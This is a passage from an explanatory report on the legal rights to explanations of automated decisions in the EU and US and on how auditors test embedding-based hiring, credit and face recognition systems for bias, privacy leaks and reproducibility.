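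Article 22 also has a stricter rule for sensitive information, including health, ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone. A solely automated decision may be based on this information only if the person has given explicit consent or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards are required in both cases. Compliance is hard to check when a model uses embeddings. If a résumé mentions sick leave, for example, its embedding may contain information about the applicant's health. To find out whether the decision used that information, an employer or regulator would have to remove it and see whether the score changes.

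Police use of face recognition to investigate crime comes under a separate EU directive, so these GDPR rights don't automatically apply to it.

### What must the explanation contain?

Legal scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding by itself. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), finding "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h).

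A phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the information.

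The CJEU held that people are entitled to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complicated. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used, and the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should also understand how the system used it.

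The CJEU also said that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This permits counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them. The CJEU didn't discuss wording changes or points in an embedding space that match no real text.

The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement. A company that gave someone a heatmap as misleading as those in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment could be describing a principle it never applied. The CJEU also held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the favourable result it sent the customer and the assessment that led to her being refused.

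The person who receives an explanation usually can't check whether it is true. The Vienna court worried that companies could supply false information. Article 15 lets people see their personal data and check that it is correct, but correct data doesn't prove that the company's explanation of the logic is right. Supervisory authorities can demand all the information they need from the company, but this works only if the company has kept enough records to reconstruct the decision.

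A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that normally denied access in such cases. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. An employer whose explanation relied on similar applicants' résumés could therefore have to show them to the authority or court, even if the rejected applicant never sees them.

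### Does Article 86 of the AI Act apply yet?

The GDPR right is of limited use to someone whose application a recruiter has genuinely reviewed, because the decision is then not solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the deployer owes this explanation, not the system's provider. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

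The high-risk systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

It is surprisingly hard to say when the right starts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026:

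- The general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Article 86 isn't among the exceptions, so on a literal reading it already applies.
- The rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk start on 2 December 2027. Until then, one could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" in the sense that Article 86 requires.
- Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply in any case.

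Every hiring system in use in December 2026 reached the market before December 2027, so Article 86 seems to be formally in force but of no help yet to most people rejected by one. The amendment doesn't address this directly, and a court could interpret it differently. It is also unclear whether replacing or retraining an encoder would count as a significant change in design. ManpowerGroup's retraining changed its scores greatly, which is a good argument that retraining should count.

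People may also not know to ask, because they may not know that a high-risk system is involved. Article 26(11) of the Act will require deployers to tell them, starting in December 2027.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect.

National law can go further. Since 2016, France has let people ask public bodies how an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them, even if an official made the final choice. The answer must include the algorithm's parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to that person's case.

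### What must a US lender tell someone it refuses?

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation, but it has long had a specific one for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The rule expressly states that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Telling them "Your similarity score was below 0.9" would presumably be insufficient for the same reason.

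Lenders normally give no more than four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits. The rule's official commentary suggests two ways to choose them when a lender uses a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. Suppose the numbers look like this:

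| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| Card balances | 10 | 30 | 24 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 32 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's largest shortfall is 20 points, for card balances. Compared with all applicants, it is 17 points, for length of credit history. The lender may use either method, so two lenders with identical models could give the same person different main reasons. Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend on a reference in the same way.

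Both methods assume that the model awards points for named factors. A lender that fed an embedding of someone's bank transactions into a classifier would first have to trace a refusal to something it could name, such as frequent overdrafts. "Your transactions resemble those of people who didn't repay" might be true, but it probably wouldn't count as specific.

### California and Colorado

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. The rules cover its use in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses already using it for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People will then be able to ask why a business used the technology, what logic it followed and what the outcome was in their case.

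The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, while the regulator's earlier drafts also covered tools that substantially help a human decide. The final rules would probably cover a candidate-ranking system if the recruiter just calls the first five names, but probably not if the recruiter understands the match scores, considers other information and has the authority to overrule the ranking.

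Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, which covers any AI system that is a substantial factor in an important decision. As passed, it requires a deployer that makes an adverse decision to tell the person the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, what data it processed, and where the data came from. The person can also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and efforts to rewrite the law continued after that, so the 2024 wording may no longer apply.

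### Would an attribution, a concept list or a counterfactual be enough?

None of these laws requires a particular technique. The CJEU has expressly said that a counterfactual can be enough in a case like Dun & Bradstreet's, but the other judgements in this table are interpretations.

| Duty | Attribution | Concept list | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Only if faithful and put into plain language | Useful if the concepts affected the decision | Can be enough |
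| AI Act, Article 86 | Covers some main elements, but not the system's role | The same | The same |
| Regulation B | Yes, if it yields specific, principal reasons | Probably the best fit, if ranked by effect | Not by itself |
| California's rules | Partly describes the logic | Partly describes the logic | Partly describes the logic |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Could supply the reasons, but not the data sources | The same | Not by itself |

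A counterfactual can be true without giving the principal reason for a decision. Suppose an applicant needs 600 points for a loan and has 595. Large debts lowered their score by 80 points, late payments by 40, and a slightly low income by 6. The smallest change that would get them the loan is a slight rise in income, so a lender could truthfully give that as the counterfactual. But the principal reasons are the debts and late payments, and a lender that named only income would mislead the applicant about what mattered most.

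Attribution also can't trace a decision to something the résumé lacks, such as a certificate. A concept list could include "no welding certificate", and a counterfactual could test the effect of adding one.

It is also hard to explain which data the system used, because an encoder reads the whole résumé, including the name, hobbies and dates. "We used your résumé" is accurate but nearly useless. If the method credits pairs of tokens, the employer can add up the credits for each part of the résumé and report, for instance, that most of the score came from the work history. The employer should confirm this by rewriting that part and scoring the résumé again.

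A reasonable explanation might combine several of these elements. The employer could tell B's owner that its software compared the full text of the résumé with the advert, that recruiters saw only applicants who scored at least 0.9, and that B scored 0.6. It could add that writing "TIG welding" instead of "GTAW" would have raised the score to 0.91. B's owner could then contest the rejection on the grounds that they had the skill the employer wanted, and ask for a human to read the résumé.

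## What must an auditor be able to see, run and change?

A rejected applicant usually can't check whether the employer's explanation is true, but an auditor with enough access to the system may be able to. The access needed depends on the question. Checking whether the software rejects more women than men requires a list of its decisions, and finding out why may require the encoder itself.

### Four levels of access

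| What the auditor gets | Questions it can answer | Explanation methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the owner says the system does, and what data went into it | None |
| Past outputs, such as ranked lists | Whether selection rates differ between groups | None |
| The ability to submit inputs and read scores | Whether a particular change to an input changes the score or the decision | Counterfactuals, and masking methods such as Distance Explainer and FIxLIP |
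| Weights, embeddings and training data | What inside the system causes a difference, and whether a repair removes it | All of them, including integrated Jacobians, BiLRP, probes and sparse autoencoders |

Documents are most useful for deciding where to look. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone who had seen the formula could have questioned it earlier. But the same training data or the same procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so documents can't establish how the finished system behaves.

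Past outputs can show that a system selected fewer women, but not that it treated equally qualified women worse, because the men and women who applied may have had different qualifications. An auditor who can submit inputs avoids this problem by changing one detail of an input at a time. If the auditor sees only decisions, and not scores, they can miss the effect of a change. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, an edit that lowers a score from 0.99 to 0.91 does not change the decision.

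Some auditors, such as GovTech with OpenAI's encoder, can get embeddings but not weights. Embeddings are enough for probes and sparse autoencoders, but not for methods that need gradients. FIxLIP also needs far fewer requests than it would if the auditor received only scores, because the auditor can calculate the scores from the embeddings.

Embeddings also let an auditor calculate how much the gender of a name changes the average score, even for adverts that nobody has tested. Suppose the auditor embeds many résumés twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and the two average embeddings differ by (0.02, 0). The average gap in similarity score for any advert is the dot product of that difference with the advert's embedding. For the advert at (0.6, 0.8), the gap is 0.012. For any advert embedding of length one, it cannot exceed 0.02, the length of the difference. This limit applies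 only to the average gap, and only for résumés like those in the test, but an auditor who tested adverts one at a time would learn nothing about the rest.

### Is it enough to query the system?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it isn't. By "black-box access" they mean being able to submit inputs and see outputs, so their argument applies even more strongly to an auditor who sees only past outputs. They give several reasons:

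- There are far too many possible inputs to test. Queries can reveal a fault, but they can't establish that there are none.
- The results depend on which tests the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can correct those cases and leave the underlying fault in place.
- Queries don't separate the system's components. At ManpowerGroup, a candidate might drop out because of the embedding, the keywords or a distance filter.
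- Explanations based only on altering inputs often mislead, and they give developers little idea of how to fix a problem.

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a chatbot doesn't pander to its users' politics. Querying it can only produce cases in which it doesn't seem to pander. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier couldn't tell from the chatbot's internal vectors whether the user was conservative or liberal. The same applies to gender in résumé embeddings, because a decision based on an embedding can't use information that the embedding doesn't contain. A single simple classifier could miss information that is there, so an auditor should try several kinds.

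Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, because it provides evidence about the system actually in use. The same tests also work after the developer changes the model's design. They accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access, but they think access to everything is often unnecessary.

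Querying the real system gives the best evidence of whether a different name would have changed a result, and the weights add little. To find the cause, an auditor also needs to change the system, for example by switching off the distance filter or replacing the encoder while keeping everything else the same. The auditor could make these changes on a separate copy of the system without affecting real applicants.

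### Secrecy, security and privacy

Developers object to giving auditors more access mainly because it could reveal trade secrets, let someone steal the model, or expose the people in the training data. The law sometimes supports these objections. The section on risk assessments in California's privacy statute, for example, doesn't require businesses to divulge trade secrets.

Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard:

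- A software interface could run the auditor's analysis without letting anyone copy the weights. The auditor could write and test the analysis on a mock model first.
- Auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear facilities.
- Contracts could impose confidentiality, as they do in financial auditing.

They acknowledge that secure interfaces are still a research problem, since some seemingly harmless outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. But they point out that developers already accept a similar risk from employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

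These safeguards seem adequate for most audits of hiring software. A harder problem is that the company under audit may not have what the auditor needs. GovTech can't hand over OpenAI's weights, and an employer that buys a finished product may not even have the embeddings. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that nobody can see every part of a complex AI system. A deployer could negotiate audit access before it buys the product, when it has the most bargaining power.

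### What it takes to replay one decision

Suppose an applicant complains six months after a rejection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe what investigators need in order to reconstruct what an AI system did. For job matching, the records would include:

- The input after preprocessing. ManpowerGroup's system has a language model rewrite each job order, and the model may word it differently next time, so the original job order isn't enough.
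- The encoder version.
- The stored vectors for the résumé and the advert.
- A snapshot of the pool that the system searched.
- The search settings, including any filters and the weight given to keywords. Large databases often don't compare a query with every vector. They follow links between nearby vectors and stop after a set amount of searching, so they can miss a candidate with a high score.
- The threshold at the time.
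- The ranked list, with scores.
- What the recruiter did, such as whose profiles they opened and whom they called.

Some complaints require only some of these. If a threshold alone decided the outcome, the investigator needs only two vectors and the threshold to confirm that résumé B scored 0.6 and needed 0.9. For a ranking, the investigator also needs the pool.

Storing all this is feasible. At four bytes per number, a vector of 3,072 numbers takes about 12 kilobytes, so a pool of 100,000 candidates takes about 1.2 gigabytes. To avoid storing a copy of the pool for every search, the deployer could record when each vector entered, changed or left the database, and rebuild the pool as it stood at any moment.

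An encoder's version is harder to record when it runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier may update it without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of which model, settings and database state produced an output. Until suppliers offer this, a deployer could check for changes by embedding the same 20 sentences every day and comparing the results. Tiny differences might come from the hardware, but a sudden large change would suggest the supplier had replaced the encoder.

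Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 covers keeping those logs. These duties will apply to hiring software when the high-risk rules start in December 2027, so many decisions made before then may be impossible to replay.

### Why old and new vectors don't mix

If a firm has replaced its encoder since the complaint, running the old résumé through the new encoder only shows what would happen today. The firm also can't compare the résumé's old vector with a new vector for the advert.

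The rotation example shows why. Suppose that updating the encoder rotates the space, so that the advert moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) and résumé B from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). If the firm hasn't re-encoded résumé A yet, its vector is still (0.8, 0.6). A and B now have identical vectors and both score 0.6, although A should score 0.96. No error message appears, because the score can still be calculated from vectors produced by different versions of the encoder.

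Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, measured the effect in face recognition. They trained an old encoder on half of the people in a dataset and a new one on all of them, with these results:

| Encoder for the new image | Encoder for the stored image | Correct identifications in a search | True matches accepted in verification |
|---|---|---|---|
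| Old | Old | 59.3% | 77.9% |
| New | New | 76.9% | 87.0% |
| New | Old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New, trained to be compatible | Old | 70.7% | 80.6% |

Both encoders worked well alone, but together they were useless. For the last row, the researchers added a term to the loss that required the new embeddings to work with the old model's final classifier as well. This allowed the two encoders to work together but made the new one slightly less accurate. With compatible embeddings on both sides, it made 74.4% correct identifications instead of 76.9%.

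Most encoders don't come with such compatibility, so engineers have tried to translate between versions afterwards. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, reports that a small learned "adapter" recovered 95–99% of the new encoder's search performance in upgrades between similar text encoders. Vejendla counted a result as correct if it matched the new encoder's own choices, whereas Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, checked whether searches returned relevant documents and found much worse results. In a typical upgrade, the best of five types of adapter reached 64% of the new encoder's performance, while keeping the old encoder gave 94.7%. Encoders with different designs seem to differ by more than a rotation, unlike McCann's copies of one model.

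Re-encoding everything takes time, and the system may use a mix of old and new encodings in the meantime. In one arrangement that Zhao and colleagues tested, the system uses the old vectors to select candidates and the new encoder to re-score them. A candidate then has to do well with both encoders, so an auditor who tests only the new one could miss the reason for a rejection.

### Stored vectors can reveal personal data

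Keeping vectors for audits creates a privacy risk, because someone who obtains them may be able to recover the text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested vec2text on two commercial encoders and an older open one. One model guesses the text from the vector. A second model embeds the guess, compares the result with the target vector and revises the text, up to five times. The attacker must be able to use the encoder but doesn't need its weights.

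With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. Training the two models took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, which many organisations could afford.

These texts had only 60 to 80 characters, and many of the health prompts may have followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…". A full résumé should be much harder to recover word for word. But an attacker might not need every word, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often names or other sensitive details were recovered. Treating a database of résumé embeddings as anonymous would be unwise.

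Adding random noise to the vectors might protect them, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) proposes an attack designed for noisy embeddings. Noise can also change who passes when margins are small, so an auditor couldn't replay a decision exactly from noisy copies. It is probably better to keep the exact vectors for a limited time, restrict who can read them, and let auditors run calculations on them without taking copies.

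### An audit, step by step

An audit of hiring software for discrimination might go like this:

1. Define the harm. "The system selects fewer women than equally qualified men for welding jobs" specifies the groups, the adverts and the decision to measure.
2. Build paired inputs that differ in one attribute. The auditor makes two versions of each résumé, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Names also suggest age, class and ethnicity, so each group needs many names. Swapping one man's name for another shows how much any change of name matters.
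3. Measure selection at the real threshold. If the system ranks candidates, the auditor adds one version at a time to a copy of the pool, so that the two versions don't compete.
4. Test whether the difference could be due to chance.
5. Look for the cause. Attributions and concept directions can suggest what to test, and the auditor then edits the text and scores it again.
6. Repair the system, for example by removing names before encoding.
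7. Retest with new résumés, because a repair may work only on the ones used to design it. The auditor should also check whether clubs or career breaks still reveal gender, and whether the system still finds qualified people.

The third step matters because the same gap in scores can have very different effects. Suppose 100 résumés have scores spread evenly from 0.85 to 0.95, and putting a woman's name on them lowers each score by 0.01. With a threshold of 0.9, the number selected falls from 50 to 40, but with a threshold of 0.8, all 100 are still selected.

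### Is the difference more than chance?

Suppose an auditor submits 100 résumés with men's names and a separate set of 100 with women's names. The system selects 50 of the first group and 35 of the second. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. A standard test of whether chance could explain the gap is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, p is the rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Here p is 85/200 = 0.425, so z = 0.15/0.070, or about 2.1. If the system really selected both groups at the same rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. By convention, statisticians call a result significant if that figure is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96.

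With 20 résumés per group and the same rates, the system selects 10 and 7. The ratio is still 0.70, but z is only about 1.0, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

The smaller audit doesn't show that the system is fair, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-point advantage for women to a 45-point advantage for men. If the true rates were 50% and 35%, an auditor with 20 résumés per group would find a significant difference only about 16% of the time, and one with 100 per group about 57% of the time. The auditor would need about 170 per group to find one 80% of the time.

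So the result of a small audit depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption in a statistical test to a legal presumption. With 20 résumés per group, the system passes if the auditor presumes it is fair, but fails if its owner has to show that any gap is small. Under the first rule, an owner who wants to pass has a reason to prefer a small audit.

The formula above is for two separate sets of résumés. If the auditor uses two versions of the same 100 résumés, the right test looks only at pairs in which the two versions got different results:

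z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the man's version passed, and c is the number in which only the woman's did. Selection totals of 50 and 35 are compatible with b = 15 and c = 0, which gives a z of 3.9, and with b = 40 and c = 25, which gives a z of 1.9. An auditor who reports only the totals therefore leaves out the most useful evidence.

Submitting the same pair again adds no information if the system always gives it the same score. The uncertainty comes from which résumés and adverts the auditor happened to choose, so a larger audit needs more of both. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, a perfectly fair system has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

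### Who should do the audit?

Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation; external auditors, whom it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it neither employs nor hires. Internal auditors usually have the most access and the least independence, while journalists are often in the opposite position.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for audits of the most advanced AI developers, most of which would also suit audits of hiring software. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures, and a separate body would audit the auditors. The paper also calls for alternatives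 to having the company pay its own auditor.

A company can get a favorable audit by shopping around even if every auditor is honest. Suppose it commissions three independent audits, each with 100 résumés per group, and the true selection rates are 50% and 35%. Each audit has about a 43% chance of missing the gap, so there is about an 81% chance that at least one will. If the company may publish only that one, the public sees a result that is accurately reported but misleading. Registering every audit before it starts would prevent this.

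### What the rules required in 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, and requires them to publish a summary of the audit. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the United States.

The audit calculates selection rates, or rates of scoring above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It normally uses records of real applicants, so it resembles the second level of access more than a paired test. If few applicants pass, a comparison at the median could miss a large gap between groups at the real threshold.

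Cen and Alur point out other weaknesses in the rules. The rules require enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't explain how to judge that. They don't specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process. They also exclude applicants whose sex or race is unknown, even if the software could infer it.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) predicted more aggressive enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces Local Law 144 among other laws. Federal policy may be moving the other way. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a federal memo in June argued that enforcement based on disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes without proof of intent, contradicts the main US law against employment discrimination.

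In the EU, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale and again after a substantial modification. Depending on the system and the available standards, the provider may do the assessment itself or need an outside body to do it. For hiring systems, this duty also won't apply until the high-risk rules do. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, and the same auditor can't serve for more than ten years in a row.

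A yearly audit may describe an encoder that the company has since replaced. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For an embedding-based system, the conditions would include the encoder version, the threshold and the search settings.

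## What have audits of embedding-based systems found?

Audits of hiring software and face recognition have repeatedly found that these systems treat groups of people differently. Auditors have had less success explaining why. The size of a disparity, or even its direction, can depend on how they set up the test.

### A résumé audit of three encoders

Wilson and Caliskan tested E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, three encoders that all derive from the language model Mistral-7B. Their résumés and job descriptions, over 500 of each, came from public datasets and covered nine occupations, including chief executives, engineers and secondary school teachers. The audit worked like this:

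1. Put a name at the top of each résumé. The researchers used 120 first names associated with Black men, Black women, White men or White women. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American.
2. Embed every version and compare it with the job descriptions for the same occupation. The researchers embedded each description with ten differently worded search instructions and averaged the scores.
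3. Select the top 10% of résumés for each job description.
4. Use a chi-square test to check whether chance could explain each group's share of the selected résumés.

The audit made over three million comparisons but produced only 27 tests of racial bias, one for each combination of encoder and occupation. The encoders significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of these tests and Black names in 8.6%, though the second figure is probably slightly off because 8.6% of 27 isn't a whole number. In the 27 gender tests, they favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%.

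The researchers also compared pairs of groups that shared a race or a gender:

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| White women and White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

Black men did worst, which separate tests of race and gender would not have revealed. The encoders favoured men overall, but within each race they favoured women more often than men. Wilson and Caliskan don't explain this difference, which may arise partly because each comparison selects its top 10% from a different pool.

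The preferences didn't follow the make-up of each occupation. For example, women's names did better in some tests for engineering jobs, where only about 15% of US workers are women. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the encoders treat White and male as a default instead of applying stereotypes about particular jobs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by examining or changing the encoders.

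### Different names reversed the result

In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, which roughly matches the ratio of White to Black people in the US. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to White names about as common as the Black ones, the encoders instead favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

Results with the population-based names are closer to what an employer's real applicants would experience, while names of equal frequency better separate the effect of race from the effect of having a rare name. But matching names on frequency can introduce other differences. The equally common White names include Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest older applicants. The Black men's names include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, so part of the penalty could reflect religion or nationality.

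The frequencies are also crude. "May" and "Hope" count as very common names because they are ordinary words. "John Williams" appears 643,330 times in the text collection, no doubt partly because of the film composer, and "Mohammad Williams" appears three times. An encoder might respond to how unusual the full name is.

Wilson and Caliskan also tested résumés that contained only a name and a job title. With these shorter résumés, the share of gender tests showing a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and all of the increase came from tests that favoured women. They report this as a 22.2% increase in biased outcomes, but the figure is in percentage points and applies only to gender. For race, the share of tests showing a significant difference rose only from 93.7% to 96.2%, but the share favouring Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%.

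A name unsurprisingly has more influence in a short text, where it makes up more of the content. The full résumés averaged 1,154 tokens, so an auditor who used one-line profiles instead could get quite different results from those real applicants would experience.

These experiments show that name frequency and résumé length explain part of the disparity, but they don't show what inside the encoders causes the rest. Because the choice of names can affect the results, an auditor should choose several lists of names in advance and publish the results for all of them. The wording of the search instruction can also affect the results. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of encoders for job recommendation, publishes its sample sizes, data splits and the prefixes it adds to texts so that others can repeat the audit.

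### How large and how common were the gaps?

A figure such as "85.1% of tests" doesn't indicate how large the gaps were. It also isn't the chance that a particular search favours White applicants, because each test pools the results for many job descriptions.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed the data from the simulated searches. For the top 50 candidates in each search with GritLM, they compared the selection rates of White men and Black men by dividing the lower rate by the higher one. The average ratio was 0.763, but individual searches ranged from 0.042 to 1.

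A common rule of thumb in the US treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, and 55.4% of the searches fell below it. Only 20.7% fell below a cut-off of 0.666, so how widespread discrimination appears in the same data depends heavily on the cut-off.

Both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what an unbiased system would produce. If software picked 50 people at random from a large pool split equally between the two groups, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time. Unbiased screening should give more even results in this study, because every résumé appears under both groups' names, but an auditor should calculate that baseline before treating 55.4% as alarming. The ratio also doesn't show which group did worse, so some of the searches with ratios below 0.8 may have favoured Black men.

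Many audits provide even less information. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 28 sets of fairness results from studies of hiring systems and found that 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary.

### Have newer models changed the picture?

The three encoders date from 2023 and 2024. The most relevant studies from 2026 use different designs, so it is unclear whether current encoders would produce the same pattern.

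*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests 14 language models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, with 24,024 paired job postings per model. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour women's names.

These are chat models, which developers train extensively on how to respond to people. Encoders usually don't get that training, so their biases may have changed in other ways. The study still gives a good reason not to assume that a 2024 result applies to a 2026 product, or that a newer product has no bias.

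*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) examines nine encoders, including two from OpenAI. The researchers embedded biographies with each encoder and trained another model to score candidates. The embeddings from all nine encoders contained substantial information about gender, and some of it remained after the researchers removed explicitly gendered words.

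They then tried adversarial training, in which one part of the model scores candidates and another is trained to predict their gender from the same internal numbers. The model learns to score well while making gender hard to predict. This consistently made the scores fairer for the original biographies, but the results were mixed for those without gendered words. The study goes further than most towards explaining the disparity, because the researchers reduced the gender information and checked whether the disparity changed.

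### Face recognition errors by group

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms from many developers. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, NIST compares demographic groups by first setting each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then measures the rate separately for pairs of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth.

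NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives these approximate results for one algorithm at a single threshold:

| Both people in the pair are | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

Disparities this large can come from a modest shift in similarity scores. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. About 1 pair in 32,000 exceeds the threshold in a group whose average score is 0.1, compared with about 1 in 740 in a group whose average is 0.2.

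The photographs were good, so image quality doesn't explain these false matches. NIST's explanation is that developers didn't train the algorithms on sufficiently diverse faces, or train them to make errors equally often for every group. Failures to recognise the same person in two photographs vary much less between groups than false matches do, and depend heavily on image quality, for example on whether a camera underexposes dark skin.

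NIST tests the algorithms without access to their internals, so its explanation for the false matches is an expert judgement. Confirming it would require retraining an encoder on different faces.

Differences in error rates between groups depend heavily on the algorithm. NIST also searched a gallery, meaning a database of stored faces, for people who weren't in it. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women returned someone. With one algorithm, roughly 40% of searches for East Asian women returned someone, about 200 times the rate for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than about three times that of East European women. The gallery contained over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which explains some, but not most, of the 200-fold gap.

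More recent results still show large gaps. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, reports an algorithm that wrongly returned someone in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women.

### Why large searches produce false matches

A false match rate of one in a million is low enough for a watchlist of 2,000 faces. But if police search a gallery of ten million faces for someone who isn't in it, the expected number of false matches is

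10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false matches is about 1 in 22,000. To keep the chance of any false match at 1% in a gallery of 19 million, the false match rate per comparison would have to be about 1 in 1.9 billion.

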